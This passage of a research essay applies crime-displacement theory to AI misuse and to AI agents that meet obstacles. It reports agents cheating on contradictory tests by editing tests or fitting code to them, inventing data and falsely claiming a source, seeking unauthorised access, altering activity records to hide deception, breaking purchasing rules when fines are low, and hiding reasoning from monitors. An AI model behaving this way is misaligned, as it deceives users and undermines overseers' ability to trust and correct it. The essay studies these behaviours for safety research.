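There is less disagreement about determined offenders. Hughes and colleagues write that safeguards do not and cannot deter motivated attackers, and the cases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic include many people who kept going after a model refused.

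### Sexualised images of real people

People have used AI to make sexual images of classmates, colleagues and celebrities without their consent. Someone who wants such an image can ask a general chatbot, pay a specialised service or run an open-weight image model. Users can tailor an open-weight model with an adapter, a small file that lets it reproduce one person's face and body.

These adapters were easy to find before sites began to remove them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on one large hosting site and found that 33,804, about 15%, were labelled as imitating a real person. Some of these may not have been for sexual images. The site later banned deepfakes of real people.

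The study argues that the ban could not undo what had already spread. Users may have kept copies on their own machines, which they could share privately or upload to other sites. This seems likely, since copying a file takes little effort, but the study did not count how many copies moved or how often people used them. Its survey gives a figure from before the ban, and measuring displacement would require matching counts from afterwards, on that site and on others.

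Those counts would have to allow for new technology. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a drastic increase in models of real people on two hosting sites in August 2024, the month a new open image model came out. It suggests that this model made deepfakes more accessible. If a similar release had followed a ban, researchers could easily have mistaken the increase for displacement. The rise also counts against the hydraulic view, because a better tool seems to have produced more of the harm.

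The files are only one of several things to count, and the counts can change very differently. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 casual users of a hosting site make 10 images each and 50 committed users make 400 each, for a total of 30,000. The site then removes every adapter of a real person. The casual users give up, while the committed ones continue at home with saved copies.

| What is counted | Before | After | Change |
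|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on the site | 500 | 0 | −100% |
| People making images | 1,050 | 50 | −95% |
| Images made | 30,000 | 20,000 | −33% |

The site could truthfully report complete success while two thirds of the images kept appearing. Those images count as displacement if the committed users had made their images on the site until the ban drove them to work at home, but as a coverage gap if they had always worked at home. The number of victims is a fourth count, and it might fall further than the number of images if committed users make many pictures of the same few people.

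Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made this kind of abuse much easier in early 2026. According to Hughes and colleagues, its image generator was promoted as having very few restrictions on sexual content, and people used it to make sexualised and violent images of real people. They needed no special skill, and X already gave them photographs to alter and an audience for the results. All three predictors suggest that many of these users would stop if Grok stopped producing such images, because they had not sought out a specialised service.

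X restricted Grok's image editing soon afterwards. A fall in images from Grok would show that the restriction worked on Grok, but not how many users stopped and how many moved to other services. Researchers would also need to compare how many visitors other services had, and how many images those services produced, before and after the restriction. The forum study ran until July 2026, but it does not make this comparison.

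In 2023, a forum member offered to make nude images of any woman for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues reason that people would not pay for these images if they could easily make them with mainstream tools, so safeguards must have been stopping some people from doing so. They suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. One advertisement can't establish a trend, and prices may also fall because the technology gets cheaper. But a rise in prices after a restriction would be a sign that the images had become harder to get.

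The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked, began to apply on 2 December 2026. With only a few days of data, researchers could not tell a lasting fall in use from a pause while users look for a replacement. Booter attacks, which are denial-of-service attacks for hire, took about six weeks to recover after the first seizures of booter websites, so researchers should probably wait at least that long before drawing conclusions.

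### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no amount of refusal training could prevent most misuse, because a model usually lacks the information needed to recognise misuse.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open a document. The harm is in the document, which the model never sees. To avoid writing phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails like this for anyone. A propagandist can also ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

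This claim is stronger than the familiar one that users can jailbreak a model. Even if no jailbreak ever worked, nothing would block these users, so they would have no reason to try one or to move to another service. Apparent displacement after a refusal may therefore often be a gap in what the model refuses, one that no training can close.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be where the harm would happen. For phishing, these include lists of dangerous websites and software that scans emails. These work the same way whether a person, a chatbot or an open-weight model wrote the message, so changing models doesn't help an offender get past them.

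The essay accepts that models should refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. The authors first put sexual images of non-consenting adults in the same group, but changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured has consented, so it can only refuse these images reliably by refusing all sexual images. They consider that a worthwhile trade-off, because far fewer people have a legitimate need for AI-generated nudes than for help with emails.

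They also recommend judging a model by how much harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. By this standard, they considered the added risk of open models substantial for sexual images of real people but low for finding software flaws. The judgement about software flaws may be out of date. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of a criminal group having an attack, probably developed with an AI model's help, on a previously unknown flaw. Google did not establish whether that model was open or closed.

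The case for refusals is that they can reduce harm without stopping everyone. Hughes and colleagues argue that even safeguards that are fairly easy to get round add enough cost and trouble to make large-scale crime less worthwhile. Their evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since poor tools and lack of skill also held offenders back, but the argument fits what criminologists have found about casual offenders. Refusals can discourage people who would not go to much trouble, while defences outside the model deal with those who would.

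Refusals may also make misuse harder to detect, a drawback that neither position fully addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that misuse is easier to spot afterwards, from an account's whole history, than by judging each request as it arrives. A company can do this only while the offender uses its service. If a refusal sends a determined user to an open-weight model, the company can no longer see what that person is doing, and the police lose a possible source of evidence. OpenAI could expose the campaign against Takaichi because the person behind it kept using ChatGPT for editing after ChatGPT had refused to help with the planning.

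The campaign seems to have achieved very little. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI found that its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, although OpenAI had probably not found all the posts. The platforms could remove the accounts without knowing which model, if any, had helped plan the campaign.

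## Whether a model chooses between routes as an offender does

The person who planned the campaign against Sanae Takaichi still wanted to discredit her after ChatGPT refused to help. Displacement by users depends on their keeping aims like this after a refusal. When the model itself is in the offender's position, it is less obvious that any aim remains after the behaviour is suppressed.

### What choosing a route requires

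In the rational-choice account, an offender who meets an obstacle weighs the rewards of another crime against its effort and risk. To choose in the same way, a model has to keep its goal when it meets an obstacle, be aware of alternatives, and compare the effort and risk of each.

We can test for all of this without knowing whether a model has desires. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) distinguishes two views of agency. The standard view ties agency to beliefs and desires, and so excludes AI. The other, which Campedelli adopts, bases agency on how far a system interacts with its surroundings, acts on its own and adapts. On this approach, a system's goal outlasts an obstacle if the system keeps working towards the same result after meeting the obstacle. The system is aware of alternatives if it tries or describes them, and it weighs the drawbacks of a route if it takes that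 route less often when the drawbacks increase.

A chat model that answers a single request has no goal left after refusing. It computes nothing more until the user writes again, so it doesn't search for other ways to produce the forbidden text, though it may have learned many. If the user then rewords the request, the goal again comes from the user.

Training has something more like a lasting goal, because the reward stays the same when developers close a loophole. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes in a coding test, training pushed the model towards the third. But training only strengthens high-scoring behaviour that the model happens to produce. It doesn't look ahead or search for alternatives, so it can't move the model towards an easy loophole that the model never stumbles on. The hydraulic view describes this process fairly well, although it is a poor explanation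 of human offenders.

Of these cases, an agent with an unfinished task is most like a burglar at a locked door. If a tool returns an error, the task is still in the agent's instructions, and the software around the model prompts it for another step.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested how agents respond to such errors by running 12 coding agents on the same 89 tasks with and without security restrictions. The strictest restrictions blocked most websites, administrator rights and changes to most system files. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they found out only when an action failed.

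The agents hardly ever gave up. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable under the restrictions, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that failed early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Most of the extra failures came from agents that ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution. The researchers also ran one agent 100 times per condition on each of two tasks. Its median cost per run roughly tripled under the restrictions, almost entirely because it abandoned the blocked path and built a substitute.

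This is good evidence that agents can keep pursuing a goal when blocked and find other ways to reach it. It doesn't show misconduct, because the tasks were harmless and the restrictions still allowed other ways to complete most of them.

Whether agents compare costs seems to depend on the model. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier for a company. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt said that a state rule required certification and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models always complied.

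The researchers then told the models that breaking the rule carried a $2,400 fine but that the company was unlikely to be caught. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% in Gemma 4, but stayed at 100% in five other models. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the fine was larger and likely. Each figure comes from at most 25 answers, so only large differences like these are informative.

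Gemini's choices under the two fines fit a comparison of costs, but its choice without a fine does not, because a model that only compared costs would have broken the rule then too. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. Gemini's situation also differed from an offender's because the company would have paid the fine, so at most the model was weighing costs on the company's behalf.

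### What does not carry over from people

Effort, fear and habit limit displacement among people, but effort seems to restrain agents much less. The agents in *Permission Denied* could spend three times as much on a task without getting tired or bored, and someone else paid. A company can limit an agent's time or budget, but the agent then stops because it has reached the limit, not because it has decided that the task isn't worth the effort.

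Fear has no clear counterpart in a model either, although information about enforcement can change what a model does even without fear. In one test by Okamoto and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast complied with the purchasing rule 8% of the time when the prompt described weak enforcement, and 92% of the time when the prompt added that another company had been fined.

Habit keeps burglars near streets they know. A model has learned from descriptions of far more methods than any burglar has practised, so an unfamiliar method may be no harder for it to turn to than a familiar one. Agents can still be repetitive. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, runs that hit the network restrictions had an average of 10.5 denied requests each, which suggests that agents often kept trying a blocked route.

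If these restraints were the only difference, we would expect more displacement from agents than from people. But agents may also lack the motive that drives displacement among people. Unlike a thief who needs money, an agent usually gets its goal from its instructions, so it has no unmet need to carry from one run into the next. If the instructions offer an acceptable way to stop, the agent may have no reason to continue.

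Training can also give a model restraints that don't depend on effort or fear. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran three coding agents on small projects that contained a forbidden action, and a filter blocked and recorded any attempt to take it. In 60 of these runs, the permitted route failed and a forbidden alternative was available. In another 30, a planted instruction told the agent to send its access credential to an outside address. The agents attempted a forbidden action in only 5 of the 90 runs, all by one agent, which used a DeepSeek model. In 19 of the 30 runs where the forbidden alternative was destructive, the agent asked a person first.

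The agents in *Permission Denied* persisted when a legitimate alternative existed, while Dhuri's agents seldom turned to an alternative that the project had marked as forbidden. This may mean that persistence and rule-breaking are separate tendencies, and that an agent can be very persistent but seldom break rules. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

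The average displacement found in crime studies therefore doesn't carry over to models, because it comes from people who get tired, worry about arrest and know only some neighbourhoods. The fear that displacement is inevitable doesn't carry over either, because it depends on a motive that remains after the act is blocked, which a model may not have.

Campedelli argues that this uncertainty is a reason for criminologists to study machines. Criminologists have mostly treated AI as a tool for their own research or for criminals. Campedelli wants them to study AI agents as actors in society, because agents increasingly deal with one another without a person in between. People may build groups of agents to commit crimes, but harm can also arise unintentionally, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high without being told to collude.

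Campedelli doubts that theories about people will explain such behaviour without changes. Models learn from human writing and may imitate human conduct, but their behaviour could become less human as developers train them on more machine-written text. Agents also lack guilt and empathy, and they may imitate one another much faster than people do. These doubts mainly concern theories of how people learn crime from each other. Theories of opportunity may transfer more easily, because they depend little on the offender's thoughts and feelings.

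### Eighteen incidents

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compared theories of crime with 18 incidents involving AI agents, all made public between February and September 2026. Their sources included developers' reports, a government report, independent investigations and a victim's account. They left out cases in which a person had directed the misuse. Most incidents happened while companies or government testers were training or evaluating models. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the agents deviant, not criminal, because they can describe a departure from the rules without attributing intent.

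In the three main groups of incidents, an agent had a goal, found the permitted route blocked and used another instead. Some agents were very persistent. In each of four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, a single copy of a model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

One agent was asked for figures on county earnings but couldn't retrieve them. It tried several improper ways to gain access, and when those failed too, it invented nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. The agent kept pursuing the same goal after each obstacle, but its misconduct changed from seeking unauthorised access to deceiving the user.

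Lemieux and Abouzeid identify three sequences that look like displacement:

- Agents set up a shared message board again four days after engineers had rebuilt the service and erased it.
- An agent that had deceived a software maintainer altered the record of its earlier activity when someone challenged it.
- An agent that could not download a public file from one server obtained it from another.

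These examples are weaker than they first appear. The message board returned to the same service, so the block failed and no new route was involved. Altering the record concealed earlier harm and may not have replaced any other action. The agent that got its file elsewhere did change place, but the file was public. Its probing for a weakness before going elsewhere was more troubling.

Many of the incidents also began differently from crime displacement. A burglar who breaks in at the front of a house after gates close off the back alley was already committing burglaries, whereas these agents started with permitted tasks and misbehaved after the permitted route failed. In 1938 the sociologist Robert Merton described people who accept a goal but lack legitimate means to reach it, and who "innovate" by using illegitimate ones. If a blocked route causes such misconduct, we can call it displacement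 because harm has risen by another route, but no earlier harm has moved. The remedy may also differ, because giving the agent a feasible task or an acceptable way to stop may work better than adding another restriction.

Lemieux and Abouzeid rated how well each theory matched the record. Theories about opportunities and about who controls a setting fitted best, while theories that depend on emotion or social bonds mostly did not fit. Rational choice theory fitted partly. Agents compared options, changed tactics and moved to easier routes, as the theory predicts. But the agent suffered none of the consequences, which fell on the developer, its partners and the victims, so there is much less reason to expect agents to give up when a route becomes harder or riskier.

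They also call for "displacement accounting after every countermeasure". A developer who closes one route would have to count how often the same behaviour occurs through other routes, before and after the change.

Restrictive deterrence is when offenders respond to the threat of punishment by changing how they offend rather than stopping. For example, a drug dealer who worries about undercover police might sell only to familiar customers. The dealer may make fewer sales, but the remaining ones are harder to detect.

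Lemieux and Abouzeid see a parallel in models that learned to hide their intent when training penalised them for reasoning openly about misconduct. Anthropic also found that it had "substantially damaged" its ability to monitor the reasoning of one line of models by exposing that reasoning to its grading system.

Displacement in a model resembles displacement of crime in its outcome, but may not have the same cause. A drug dealer takes precautions because he expects punishment. Training changes a model's parameters after each attempt, which can make concealed misconduct more likely even if the model doesn't anticipate a penalty. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that nobody has shown that the mechanisms are the same.

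The 18 incidents can't show how common this behaviour is, because the collection includes only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, and no cases in which an agent met an obstacle and stopped. Only the UK AI Security Institute reported how many runs it had examined, and 10 of its 122 runs contained an unauthorised action. The institute had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so this 8% isn't a rate for ordinary use.

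Technical explanations account for much of the same evidence. Training might have rewarded plausible but false answers, which would explain the invented earnings figures without a theory of blocked goals. Faulty test environments and vague instructions could explain other incidents. Anthropic at first attributed its incidents mainly to faults in its test setup, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Although the facts about what the models did had not changed, it later concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

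### Tasks that could not be done honestly

A controlled experiment can separate some of these explanations. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. They told the agent to follow the specification, said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and forbade changes to the test file.

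Five models completed each task under six conditions, for a total of 600 runs. A run counted as cheating if the model edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their combined 240 runs and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

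In half of the runs, the prompt warned that a human auditor would review every file change. The odds of cheating were about 40% lower with the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple tests (p = 0.093). The difference also varied by model. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of runs without the warning and 75% with it, while the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen hardly changed.

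The notice seems to have changed what some agents considered more than what they did. The share of cheating runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned possible detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. In a study that randomly assigned agents to teams, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), telling agents that an auditor read their chat did not make them talk less, but a message from a teammate who admitted cheating led more of them to cheat.

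Ozer and Nti later added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, that it should leave that test failing and explain why, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. They ran seven models 40 times each, and none cheated in any of the 280 runs. In the matching runs without the sentence, the five models that sometimes cheated did so 88% of the time.

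This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed drive to pass tests, which we would expect to make at least a few of the models cheat anyway. More likely, the original prompt gave them two instructions that couldn't both be met, and five of the seven models usually favoured the one that defined success. In their reasoning, the models almost always recognised the contradiction, so they had not overlooked the specification.

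But the sentence settled a priority, ruled out fitting code to the faulty test, and gave agents an honest way to finish. Any one of these changes might have been enough. The sentence also changed the goal, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent does when it keeps its goal and loses only the means of reaching it.

The original prompt tried to block one way of cheating by forbidding agents to edit the test file. Counting the two models added later, agents cheated in 467 runs. They edited the test file in 27 of these and changed their own program to pass the faulty test in the other 440. The ban may have displaced cheating from the tests to the program, or the agents may have preferred to change the program anyway. The researchers would have to run the same tasks without the ban to find out.

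Conflicting instructions may cause other kinds of misconduct. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) reports that agents invented facts, such as error codes, when no honest response would satisfy all their rules. A company that adds a rule to prevent one kind of harm could therefore cause another by leaving its agent with no honest answer that the rules permit.

Clearer instructions don't always solve the problem. The UK AI Security Institute found that mistakes in its prompts had left some agents without a permitted solution, but other agents behaved in the same way with correct prompts. Okamoto and colleagues told their purchasing assistants to follow all laws whatever the user asked. When a user mentioned an urgent deadline, 11 of the 12 models still complied with the law less than half the time. But in that test they told the models only that a regulation covered such purchases, not what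 it required, so some ambiguity remained.

Ozer and Nti's results also give reason to distrust what models say they would do. GPT-5.6 chose no shortcuts in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 86% of the programming runs. Criminologists have learned a lot about displacement by interviewing burglars, but researchers studying models have to watch what agents do when a route closes.

### An experiment that would show displacement

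To show displacement, researchers need to give the same agent the same task with one harmful route open in some runs and closed in others, while a second stays open throughout. They can start identical copies of an agent in both conditions, which makes the comparison cleaner than in criminology, where nobody can observe the same burglar on the same street on the same night both with and without a gate.

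Call the routes A and B. The displaced share is the rise in the use of B divided by the fall in the use of A:

displaced share = (B when A is closed − B when A is open) / (A when A is open − A when A is closed)

In an invented example, an agent is asked to gather information on the patients in a drug trial, but the rules put some of that information off limits. The agent has two routes to the forbidden information, the patient database and a file with the same details. With both open, it takes forbidden information from the database in 60 of 100 runs and from the file in 5. When the database is closed, database use falls to 0 and file use rises to 23. The displaced share is (23 − 5) / (60 − 0), or 30%. If the agent still used the file in only 5 runs, the file would be a coverage gap.

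Existing experiments each have part of this design. Davidovich and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without obstacles but did not measure harmful alternatives. Dhuri supplied forbidden alternatives but never ran the same tasks with the permitted route working. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open models a simulated bank with a limit on transfers, and either blocked forbidden transfers or let them through. They counted attempts separately from completed transfers, which matters because a blocked agent may keep trying. But their main comparison is between attempts when transfers were blocked and completed transfers when they were not. A test of displacement needs both counts in both conditions.

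Researchers would need further tests to show that the agent chooses between routes as an offender does. They could make route B slower, more complicated or easier to detect, and see whether agents use it less. If agents use it just as often, they are finding another route without weighing its disadvantages. Researchers could also tell some agents about the block in advance and see whether this deters them.

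The experiment should also include a legitimate way to finish or stop, and vary how clearly the instructions describe it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, is a useful example. It pairs each task in which the agent should stop with a near-identical one in which it should continue, and varies whether the instructions say that stopping is acceptable. An agent that has only become more reluctant to act will do badly on the tasks in which it should continue.

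About 55 runs in each condition would usually be enough to detect a jump from 5% to 23%. Detecting a rise from 3% to 6% would take about 750 in each, far more than Dhuri's 15. Running that many is affordable at least for small tasks, since Ozer and Nti's 600 runs cost $14.23 in total.
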